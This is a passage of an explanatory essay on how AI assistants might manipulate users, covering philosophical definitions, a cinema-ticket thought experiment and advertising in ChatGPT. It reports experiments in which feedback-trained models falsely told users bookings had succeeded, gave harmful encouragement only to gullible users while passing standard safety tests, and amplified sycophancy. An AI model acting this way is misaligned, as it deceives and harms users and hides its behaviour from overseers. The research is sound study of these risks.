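Version C fails every test, though for different reasons. The assistant hides who is paying for the offer and that it waited until the user was tired to make it. A user would ordinarily assume that an assistant suggesting a film after a hard day is trying to be helpful. Susser and colleagues describe a close parallel, a psychiatrist's advertisement shown to people who probably have depression at the times of day when they feel worst, and they would condemn it as manipulative. Under the Mistake Account, the problem is that the user is wrong about whom the offer serves and is drawn to an immediate treat while too tired to compare it with an early night. Under Sunstein's account, the system clearly fails to respect the user's capacity for reflection, because it waited until that capacity was at its lowest.

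Changing one part of Version C at a time shows where the accounts disagree. Suppose first that the assistant discloses that the cinema is paying for the offer, and that the system waited until the user was tired because tired people say yes more often. A company is unlikely to write this, but it would leave nothing hidden, so on the hidden-influence account the offer would no longer be manipulative. A user who accepted would be acting on a bad reason, but knowingly. The user is still tired, however, and if tiredness leads them to overrate an evening out, the system is still exploiting that mistake. Sunstein's definition gives a less certain answer, because the disclosure invites the user to stop and think, while the timing makes it unlikely that they will.

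If the payment stays secret but the offer arrives at a random moment, for a film the user would have picked anyway, Susser and colleagues would still object. On their account, secretly steering a decision is manipulation even when the user would have made the same choice. A supporter of the Mistake Account would have to ask whether the user's false belief about the assistant's motives affected the decision. A user who would have bought the ticket just as readily from a labelled advertisement may have been misinformed without being manipulated. This is a problem for anyone writing rules for assistants, because two users could receive the same secret advertisement and only one of them be manipulated.

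A tester using the DeepMind framework would have a more practical problem: the replies alone would not show how Version C differs from Version A. The framework's list of mechanisms includes "lack of transparency", which fits Version C exactly, but a tester would know to apply it only after seeing the cinema's contract and the rule about timing.

The assistant may not even have a rule about timing. A system rewarded for selling tickets could learn by trial and error that offers do better late on a working day, without anyone at the cinema or the assistant company deciding to target tired people. The user would be as tired and as badly informed as if someone had planned it. Susser and colleagues require that someone intended the hidden influence, so if the payment were disclosed and only this learned timing remained hidden, it would not count as manipulation under their definition. It could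 still count under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which depends only on what an output is likely to do.

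## The view that manipulation needs no intention

Philosophers wrote most definitions of manipulation with people in mind. Susser and colleagues' definition and Noggle's early account both require someone to manipulate on purpose. When a ticket-selling system learns by itself to approach tired people, nobody is manipulating them on purpose. Researchers also disagree about whether a language model wants or means anything.

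One response is to attribute intentions to the model. Michael Klenk, professor of practical philosophy at the University of Technology Nuremberg, instead defines manipulation in a way that doesn't require intention.

### Influence indifferent to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, sets two conditions for manipulation. First, the influence must have a goal, which rules out accidents such as a very tall person intimidating a stranger. Second, the choice of method must not be explained by the fact that it shows the target reasons to think, feel or act as intended. Manipulators use whatever works, so they may use an honest method, but they would have dropped it for one that worked better.

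Under the second condition, even sound arguments can be manipulative. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects such arguments to win the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating them, and compares her case to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the bullshitter, unlike a liar trying to hide the truth, doesn't care what is true.

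Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021) formally defines a manipulator as someone who intentionally uses some method on a target and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons. Klenk's later work replaces the intention with a function. A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel has the function of keeping people paying, whatever its designer intended. A shop owner might switch on an automatic test that shows visitors two page designs and keeps whichever sells more. If the winning design contains a trick, the shop manipulates its customers, even though the owner never thought of the trick and may not have looked at the page.

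Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, considers manipulation from the victim's side. Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Whatever is wrong with Othello's belief would still be wrong if Iago turned out to be a machine. That seems right, but Klenk explains the wrong as an injustice done to Othello, and explaining how a machine without intentions commits an injustice is no easier than explaining how it manipulates.

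### Careless advice that does no harm

Klenk originally called manipulation "careless" influence but later changed the word to "indifferent", because "careless" made people picture someone lazy. The difference matters for ordinary bad advice, since an adviser can aim to show people good reasons and do it badly. If an assistant recommends a café that closed last month, the advice is careless. It is not manipulation on Klenk's account, provided that the assistant gave it because it seemed to answer the question.

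Advice that helps people can fail the test. For example, a watch might buzz when its wearer has sat still too long. The buzz passes if the makers chose it because it reminds people of a good reason to stand up. It is manipulative if they chose it because buzzing watches get more use, and would have kept it even if it reminded nobody of anything. The wearer feels the same buzz and gets the same exercise in both cases. Klenk discusses notifications from the meditation app Headspace in much the same way.

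Many parents and most sellers fail the test too. Klenk accepts this in the 2021 paper and replies that manipulation need not be wrong. The reply is consistent, but it weakens the word as a criticism, which is largely how people use it. It also fits poorly with the 2024 paper, which treats manipulation as something designers should avoid. In that paper, Klenk concedes that all generative AI might be manipulative by this standard, which "would not be at all helpful".

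El-Sayed and colleagues also do not require intention for manipulation. They ask what a reply is likely to do to the user's reasoning, while Klenk asks why the system produced it. The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about the politician, whose arguments are rational persuasion if one looks only at their effect on voters. Klenk's question is harder to answer from a transcript. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and a reader cannot tell which from the words alone.

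### Four features of manipulation by AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that definitions of manipulation draw on, without offering a single definition. It also reviews ways to measure each feature, none of which requires access to a mind.

| Feature | Question | Possible check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the user raise the system's reward in training? | Map what affects what, and look for a route from the system's output through the user's beliefs or mood to the reward | A system may never act on an incentive it has |
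| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were planning for the effect? | Change the situation so that the usual tactic stops working, and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence | Researchers do not agree on how to measure this or how much is enough |
| Covertness | Are users unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Ask them, or test whether they can predict what it will do | The question itself may prompt people to say they noticed something |
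| Harm | Are users worse off than they would have been? | Compare them with similar users whom the system did not influence | Someone has to decide what counts as worse off |

Carroll and colleagues say a system has "intent" when one can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective, which does not require a conscious purpose. They want to separate patterns of behaviour from chance events. For example, an assistant that frightens users whenever their subscriptions are about to lapse differs from one that frightens one user in ten thousand by chance. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same distinction to interpret the word "purposefully" in the draft European law.

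Carroll and colleagues' view is close to Klenk's, whose appeal to functions also excludes accidental effects. They disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must, because people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Klenk thinks people can see manipulation coming and still fall for it.

Harm is difficult to measure because influence is often the point of a system. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises exists to change what pupils believe. If researchers counted any change from a person's earlier state as harm, everyone who learned something from the news would count as harmed. Testers also cannot infer an assistant's effect from its wording. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after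 asking an assistant for everyday advice. In some conditions the assistant had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. The researchers then scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. The scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

### How ratings become behaviour

Incentive is the feature that best explains how manipulation could arise without anyone ordering it. Developers commonly train assistants on people's reactions to their answers, in a cycle like this:

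1. The model answers many requests, and people give each answer a thumbs up or down, or pick the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. Some methods skip this step and use the ratings directly.
3. Training adjusts the assistant so that answers with high rewards become more likely.
4. The developer may then collect ratings for the new version and repeat the process.

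The cycle does not record why people preferred an answer, so training reinforces whatever they liked about it, whether that was its clarity and truth or its flattery.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of the third step. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this kind of training.) In an idealised version,

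new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters choose between an answer that goes along with a user's mistake and one that corrects it, and that they pick the agreeable answer 55% of the time. The usual method of turning choices into rewards then gives agreement an advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Suppose also that the model originally agreed with such mistakes 20% of the time, and that all agreeable answers earn the same reward, as do all corrections. With β at 1, it will agree 23% of the time. With β at 10, it will agree 65% of the time, although the raters are no more biased than before.

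Training of this kind can only change how often the model produces answers it already sometimes gives. If a model almost never endorses a particular mistake, training will hardly change that unless the reward for endorsing it is very large.

### The 2024 experiments

Carroll also helped lead an early test of how far this process could go. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model of that year, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at first in most settings.

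In one setting, a simulated user asked the assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. These users disliked hearing about errors, and after training the model often told them that the booking had gone through, or questioned whether they should travel, for instance because of the weather. In a second setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to play down the risks when users were undecided about a harmful step, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

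Real users would not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers ran the second setting again with a mixed population. Only 2% of the users now gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, giving harmful encouragement to the susceptible 2% and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. A random sample of a hundred conversations would contain about two bad ones on average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

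The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety data, even as 75% of the training material, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

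Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In it, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described deceiving users for their own benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, so it is not reliable evidence either that the model intended to manipulate users or that it meant well.

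These experiments showed what training can do, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. The researchers used only simulated users, designed to reward bad behaviour, and the conversations lasted only a turn or two. They admitted that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. But the effect also appeared in other models, the largest about three times the size of the first.

### Feedback training since then

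A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the error and 64 that corrected it. The replies that accepted the error earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Next, they had a model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where accepting the error had earned the higher average reward, and more likely to correct the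 user on the rest.

Human raters may be less to blame than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets in which people chose between answers. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. But when users made invalid moral claims, voters on the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while raters in a project that recruited people from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

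The two studies are compatible. A preference can be weak on average and strong on certain questions, and the arithmetic above shows how training could magnify even a weak one. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human choices, so their study does not show how much sycophancy such training would produce.

The researchers trained models on the judgements of other AI systems, which many developers now use in place of human raters. They had a language model write marking guides for 20 worthy values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The request never mentioned sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained with these guides wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained with guides that favoured the opposite values. The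 difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

A three-point gap is small compared with what the 2024 models learned to do, and neither 2026 study found a released assistant that singled out gullible users. But the studies do show that rewards for wrongly agreeing with users can arise without anyone intending them.

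### Defect, bias or manipulation

A critic could accept all this evidence and still reject the word "manipulation". If flawed training makes a model flatter people, the critic would call that a defect or a bias, just as we call a car's brake failure a defect and not an assault. The critic would reserve "manipulation" for those who choose to manipulate. Saying "the assistant manipulated her" may even help the company that made the assistant, because it blames something that cannot be held responsible.

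"Bias" is accurate because these errors lean in one direction, but the word also covers a model's preference for American spelling, which doesn't persuade anyone. The booking experiment suggests a better reason for a separate word. When the researchers filtered out the false confirmations, training produced discouraging remarks about the trip instead, because the model still lost its good rating if it admitted an error. Repairing an ordinary defect, such as a faulty brake, doesn't produce another with the same effect. Engineers who thought they had a defect would have stopped after the first repair. The researchers had to look at what the training rewarded to find the second tactic.

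Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for a system's safety even when people speak of the system's intent. Developers choose what to reward, and since 2024 they have had published warnings about the possible effects of training on user ratings. They could therefore reasonably have predicted the outcome, which was the standard Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander set in 1999. In a 2022 chapter, Klenk likewise calls manipulation a kind of negligence. Users disagree about the cause of ChatGPT's flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some thought it was a by-product of training, while many thought it was a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged.

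The critic can agree that the developer is responsible, since manufacturers are also responsible for defects. Whether to call the behavior manipulation matters more when a rule forbids manipulation by name. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. A rule like the British one could cover manipulation that a system learned in training, without requiring a court to decide what a language model intended.

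### A ticket nobody paid for

In Version C of the cinema offer, the cinema paid and the system waited until the user was tired. Version D has neither the payment nor the plan. The developer trains the assistant only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Over several rounds of training, it starts offering films to people who sound worn out, because those offers get the best ratings. The user reads the same words on Thursday evening as before.

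Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because nobody intended the timing. On Klenk's account it probably is, because the timing resulted from ratings and the training did not take into account whether the user had good reason to go out. Klenk suggests comparing what a system does with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The developer could instruct a copy of the assistant only to help the user decide. If the copy mentions tomorrow's early start, or waits until Saturday, that suggests the original was indifferent to the user's reasons, though the copy might just be worse at choosing the moment.

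The four features give the developer more to check. The incentive is plain from the training method. To test for intent, the developer could run hundreds of pairs of conversations that differ only in how tired the user sounds, and see whether the offers depend on this. A consistent difference would rule out chance, though not everyone would accept it as a sign of planning. Interviews could show whether users have any idea why the offer came when it did. To measure harm, the developer could send some offers at random times and ask both groups the next day whether they were glad they went. The original thumbs up doesn't measure this, because users gave it before the film had kept them up.

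If they were glad, Version D has done no obvious harm, and the ratings may partly reflect what tired people enjoy. Under Klenk's account, it would still be manipulation if the training would have kept the offer whether or not people were glad, as long as they kept giving it a thumbs up. In Version A, by contrast, the reminder appears because the user asked for it on Monday. A user who suspected Version D of manipulation could ask the assistant why it had suggested a film, but the same training would also shape its answer.

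## The Cambridge view: assistants that serve someone else's purposes

The film offer in Version D was unpaid, but researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge are more worried about paid offers. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (Harvard Data Science Review, December 2024), Chaudhary and Penn warn that companies could start trading in people's plans. An assistant would learn of a user's plan in conversation, the assistant's owner would sell another company the chance to influence that plan, and the assistant would then do the influencing.

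### From attention to intention

The name is a play on the attention economy, the business of holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers. Georgetown Law's *The Attention Economy and the Collapse of Cognitive Autonomy* describes how it works on social media. The platform builds a profile of each user, and advertisers bid in automatic auctions to show that user an ad. The longer people stay, the more auctions the platform can run.

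Chaudhary and Penn describe the intention economy as the attention economy "plotted in time". Advertisers can already buy present attention through those auctions, or future attention by renting a billboard for next month. An assistant could also let them bid on what a particular person might do. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) quotes two lines that Chaudhary and Penn imagine an assistant using. The first, "Have you thought about seeing Spiderman tonight?", results from a bid for attention now. The second, which offers to book a ticket for someone who feels overworked, results from a bid on a possible future, because it builds on a plan the user has mentioned but not acted on.

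A signal of intent is anything that helps predict such a plan. Some signals are explicit, as when a user says they want to see a film before it closes. Others are implicit, such as the user's sentence rhythm, vocabulary, politics or how well they respond to flattery. A search for cinema times shows only that someone may want to see a film, while a conversation may also reveal that they want to go with a sister they have quarrelled with, are short of money, and tend to give in when someone praises their taste. Chaudhary expects the intentions that persist to be worth the most to advertisers.

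Karina Vold and Jess Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre had made a related argument in *Privacy, Autonomy, and Personalised Targeting* in 2019. They held that people should worry about how companies use personal data as well as how they collect it. A company that can work out someone's traits from their online behaviour can tailor its messages to those traits, so people who lose privacy can lose autonomy as a result.

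Chaudhary and Penn think language models could influence even what people "want to want", a phrase they take from the writer James Williams. Someone who stays in every evening may wish they were the kind of person who goes out. An assistant that encouraged this wish could sell them many tickets instead of one.

### From a remark to a sale

The article gives a long string of verbs for what companies could do with human plans, starting with "elicit" and ending with "commodify". Its argument comes down to about six steps, which might go like this for the cinema ticket:

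1. **Elicit.** On Thursday the assistant asks how the user's week has been.
2. **Infer.** The user's short, flat reply suggests tiredness, and Monday's conversation suggests that they still want to see the film.
3. **Record.** The system stores both facts with everything else it has kept about the user.
4. **Forecast.** It estimates that the user will probably go out this week, and is likeliest to accept an offer this evening.
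5. **Bid.** The cinema and a video streaming service compete for the chance to turn that forecast into a sale.
6. **Steer.** The cinema wins, and the assistant words and times its offer to suit this user.

Ordinary online advertising already includes versions of the middle steps. The first and last are newer, because the program that delivers the offer can also prompt the user for the information that makes the offer work. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, point out that language models "prompt back". They cite research in which models inferred personal details from harmless-looking exchanges and could steer a conversation to draw out more.

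The first four steps are not manipulative in themselves, because the reminder in Version A also depends on an assistant that listens, remembers and guesses when the user will be free. Chaudhary and Penn think the problem starts when the assistant acts on a bid that the user cannot see. It then uses what it knows about the user to serve the highest bidder, while the user still treats its suggestions as help. Chaudhary says people should ask "whose interests and purposes these so-called assistants are designed to serve".

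This is close to the hidden-influence test, and Version C fails both for much the same reason. But hidden payment can't be Chaudhary and Penn's only objection, because they also object to the forecast, the flattery and the timing, all of which would remain if the assistant disclosed the bid.

### Why a comforting assistant matters

According to the University of Cambridge release, assistants will mimic users' personalities and anticipate the replies they want, which users will find comforting. That comfort builds trust, which makes people easier to manipulate.

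Chaudhary and Penn's earlier paper describes one way this could happen, which they call "mirroring and steering". A writing assistant trained on someone's own messages suggests the end of a sentence. The person accepts the suggestion because it sounds like something they would have written, and later suggestions gradually change what they say. The paper compares this to the "snap to grid" setting in drawing software, which pulls a hand-drawn line onto the nearest grid line but leaves the person feeling that they drew it.

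They support this with studies of simpler tools. In a 2012 study, people doing a pointing task still felt in control of their actions while a computer helped them, up to a certain level of help. In a 2020 study, people who followed a program's suggested words wrote more predictable text. A 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues is more relevant to the worry, because its writing assistant offered opinionated text whenever the writer paused for three-quarters of a second, and the writers' own views shifted. But moving a cursor is very different from choosing a film or a candidate, and none of these studies tested an assistant with a long memory and a friendly manner that was trying to sell something. Trust can also make steering harder to sustain, since people who trust an assistant because its advice has been good may stop when it recommends three bad films in a row. Experiments are needed to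 find out how these effects balance.

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, also at the Leverhulme Centre, imagined an extreme case in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). A woman uses an app that imitates her dead grandmother and at first finds it comforting. When her free trial of the premium version ends, the imitation begins to recommend a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. The case exposes a weakness in relying on labels. The woman would learn from a "sponsored" label that the recommendation was paid for, but she would still hear it in her grandmother's voice.

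### What the researchers had seen by 2024

Chaudhary and Penn wrote that the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality" when their article appeared. As evidence that companies had this aspiration, they cited public statements, developer tools and a program that plays a board game.

The statements are weaker evidence than they look, because none of them is about selling knowledge of users' intentions. In 2023 OpenAI asked for "data that expresses human intention" to train its models on, and gave long-form writing as an example. A product director at the online shopping company Shopify said that chatbots were coming in "to explicitly get the user's intent", which shop assistants also do when they ask whether a customer needs help. Varsity's *AI could manipulate decision-making processes, Cambridge researcher says* quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, predicting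 that models will work out a person's intention and desire and present information "in the best possible way". Any useful assistant has to work out what its user wants. Better evidence is Microsoft's February 2023 announcement, reported in the 2024 paper, that it would create "new value for advertisers" by building language models into its search engine, Bing.

The main developer tool they cite is Apple's App Intents, which connects apps to the voice assistant Siri. In this kind of programming, an "intent" is an action that an app can perform, such as starting a workout or sending a message. The documentation's reference to predicting "actions someone might take in future" is therefore less ominous than it sounds beside the rest of the argument. By 2026, according to *App Intents*, a question on Apple's developer forum, Siri could use these intents to act inside other companies' apps without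 requiring set phrases. That makes Siri better at carrying out plans, and a market in intentions could make use of it, but it is not itself a market.

Meta's game-playing program, CICERO, is the most substantial evidence. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate, form alliances and often break them, so a good player has to guess what others secretly intend. CICERO used a planning module to choose a strategy and a separate, small language model to write messages that advanced it, whereas an ordinary chatbot of the time just produced a likely reply. Meta said CICERO played at a human level. Its developers also warned that such an agent might learn to nudge the person it was talking to towards an objective, which could be teaching them a skill or defrauding them.

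CICERO showed by 2022 that a program could plan a conversation around someone else's likely moves, but not how well this would work on customers. A player's score in Diplomacy depends on good moves as well as persuasive messages, so a high score doesn't show how much the messages helped. Players also know that their opponents want to win, while the user of a helpful assistant doesn't suspect it of having competing aims. Chaudhary and Penn also read meaning into the program's name, which Meta took from a Roman orator, and into a lead developer's move to OpenAI. Neither is much evidence of what either company planned to sell.

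### The auction inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, a little over a year after the article appeared. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free tier and the cheapest paid tier see ads that are labelled and separate from the answer. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, not the chats. At launch, OpenAI barred ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation, find out why they saw a particular ad or, on the free tier, remove ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

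OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, lists "the context and intent of the current conversation" among the signals the system uses. An advertiser describes the conversations in which its product might be relevant and sets the most it will pay per click. OpenAI suggests starting at three to five dollars. A "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" then determines the winner.

In the textbook version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user is describing a tiring week. A cinema bids $4 a click and scores 0.5 for relevance, which gives 2.0. A restaurant bids $3 and scores 0.8, which gives 2.4. The restaurant wins and pays $2.50, because 2.50 × 0.8 is 2.0. If the user had also mentioned a film on Monday, and this raised the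 cinema's score to 0.7, the cinema would win with 2.8 and pay about $3.43. The user's remark would then have changed both the winner and the price, even though neither company read the conversation.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes what happens before the auction. The system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for advertisements that might match. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates, and further checks remove any that are irrelevant or break the rules. A different model writes a neutral introduction for each remaining advertisement. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, says the system interprets "multi-turn intent", meaning what a user wants over several messages.

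Several steps of the Cambridge chain therefore exist. ChatGPT's advertising system infers what people want, can draw on a record of past chats, and lets companies bid. It also makes forecasts of a sort, since advertisers can ask it to aim for purchases instead of clicks. Brokers are now involved too. *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Amazon began selling space in ChatGPT to selected American advertisers in September, while OpenAI kept control of which advertisement runs and when. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes similar deals with two companies whose software places bids across the web.

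But OpenAI's description lacks the first and last steps, which were the most distinctive part of the forecast. Nothing in it suggests that ChatGPT asks questions to gather signals for advertisers. The answers come from separate models and code, and OpenAI says advertising does not influence them. The result looks much more like Version B than Version C. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* goes further than Chaudhary and Penn and imagines companies trading people's "emerging uncertainties" like financial derivatives. OpenAI has described nothing of that kind either.

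A labelled advertisement can still exploit a user's tiredness or stress. A system optimised for purchases could learn to target tired users, as in Version D, and a hard week at work would probably not count as a sensitive subject. An outsider would need OpenAI's delivery records to find out whether this happens. In March, OpenAI reported that advertising had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the advertisements. It did not say what the metrics were, and the low dismissal rate may mean that some people didn't notice the advertisements.

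### What has changed since February

The search-industry writer John Battelle (2026) thought OpenAI's first advertisements looked harmless. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, he compared them with the plain sponsored links that Google started with 25 years earlier, but he expected something much more sophisticated within a few years. He noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right in its announcement to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". But OpenAI also listed the independence of ChatGPT's answers there among the things that "will always remain true", so it would break a promise if it put advertising into the answers themselves.

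The advertising formats changed quickly. The first advertisers paid each time an advertisement appeared. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced payment by the click and described many conversations in ChatGPT as "active and decision-oriented". In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced picture advertisements that appear while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. These advertisements sell the time people spend waiting, which is the oldest form of the attention economy.

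Sponsored Agents are closer to what Chaudhary and Penn feared. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September, describes a test in which users who click on an advertisement can chat with an agent sponsored by a business. The agent can ask questions, listen to objections and recommend the sponsor's products, so one program can perform the first and last steps of the chain. The user has at least clicked on an advertisement first and should know whose agent it is.

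Similar advertisements already run on Meta's platforms. Emarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reports that the advertising company Smartly credits its chat format with five times the sales of Meta's basic advertisements. The figure is weak evidence of how persuasive the chat is, because Smartly sells the format and people who choose to chat with a shopping agent are probably already more interested in buying.

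The business has grown fast from a small base. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October the ad service covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. The marketing speaker Matt Britton cites an estimate by the data company Similarweb that sponsored results appeared in 26% of American desktop conversations with ChatGPT in June, up from 14% in May.

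OpenAI's advertising revenue is still modest. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, or about $83 million a month. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) had reported a goal of $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if OpenAI had earned $83 million every month from February through August, it would have needed to average nearly six times that amount a month for the rest of the year to reach the 2026 goal.

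### Other companies, and shopping agents

Far more advertising money goes to AI-assisted search than to chatbots. Beet.TV's *Chatbot Conversations Are Capturing Consumer Intent Before Brands Even Know It* (2026) cites forecasts by the research firm Emarketer of $26.42 billion for advertising around AI search in 2026 and $0.96 billion for advertising in chatbots. According to the news site Coinlive, Google was cautious in spring 2026 about placing advertisements in its AI search features and had not officially put any in its Gemini app. This may be because Google has more to lose, as its search advertising brought in $77.25 billion in the first quarter of that year.

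Meta took a different approach, announcing in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may later see an advertisement for boots. The assistant itself sells nothing in this case, but Meta uses remarks from a seemingly private conversation to infer what the user wants, then acts on them in another service, where the user is less likely to notice the connection.

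Some companies have refused advertising or given it up. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) describes Anthropic's campaign before the 2026 Super Bowl, which used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". It also notes that Microsoft already supported advertisements in its assistant, Copilot. The blogger Mitra reports that the AI search company Perplexity withdrew its advertisements after they made the product worse to use. These decisions show that the intention economy is not inevitable, at least while some users will pay for an assistant. But they do not rule out steering, because a retailer that builds on such a company's model can still use the system prompt to make the assistant favour certain products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tests how well such instructions work in a realistic online shop.

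Shopping agents, which compare products and sometimes buy them for the user, could make the last step of the chain harder to see. A user who asks for three suitable hotels may never learn that there was a fourth, or whether anybody paid to keep it off the list. According to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About the Ecommerce Advertising Landscape* (2026), Google and Shopify launched a shared standard for purchases through AI in January 2026, and Copilot began to let people check out inside the chat that same month. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, written for British advertising agencies, describes a shift "from influencing people to influencing agents" and cites an estimate that spending with the help of AI agents could rise from $944 billion in 2026 to $3.35 trillion in 2030.

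### The case for paid suggestions

Companies paid for recommendations long before computers existed. Conversable Economist is only partly persuaded that the intention economy is new, and notes that Vance Packard's book *The Hidden Persuaders* described the commercial manipulation of people's desires in 1957. Chaudhary and Penn accept that some of what they describe sounds like better-targeted advertising, but they argue that language models can work on a higher order of intention by shaping what people want to want. This part of their forecast has the least evidence. The advertisers Packard described also tried to change the kind of people their customers wished to be, and nobody has shown that an assistant does it better.

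Paid suggestions can also help the people who receive them. Someone with a broken boiler is glad to hear of a plumber, even one who paid to appear. An auction that rewards relevance gives advertisers a reason to avoid people who don't want their products. OpenAI adds that advertising helps pay for a free service with more than a billion weekly users, many of whom presumably could not afford a subscription. CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet law and policy, replies that the advertiser becomes a second customer, with more money than the first. It argues that the developer eventually starts shaping users to suit advertisers instead of improving the tool for users. Separating advertisements from answers does not remove that temptation, because the company still decides what sort of assistant to build.

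In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), only 26% of consumers found AI advertisements helpful, and nearly half thought that commercials would undermine a chatbot's credibility. The advertising trade is more hopeful. AdExchanger's *When Conversation Becomes Inventory* suggests that conversational AI "may monetize intention", and predicts that advertisements in a conversation will feel "less like interruptions and more like guidance". The article presents this as a benefit, though Chaudhary and Penn could quote the same sentence as a warning. The article also calls for clarity about who is paying.

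Penn says these developments are not necessarily bad but could be destructive, and he puts his hope in public awareness. The phrase "intention economy" was originally hopeful. Doc Searls used it as the title of a 2012 book arguing that markets work best when customers announce what they want and sellers respond, instead of spying on customers to guess. ProjectVRM's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (2026) returns to that idea and suggests that AI agents could at last make it practical. An agent that represents a buyer already has the buyer's preferences, so sellers would have no attention to capture and no desire to manufacture. The agent would go through most of the steps in the Cambridge chain. It would ask, infer, record and forecast, and companies would still compete for the sale. But they would compete by making the buyer a better offer, and the agent would take no money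 from them.

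## The view that AI persuasion is mostly argument, and limited

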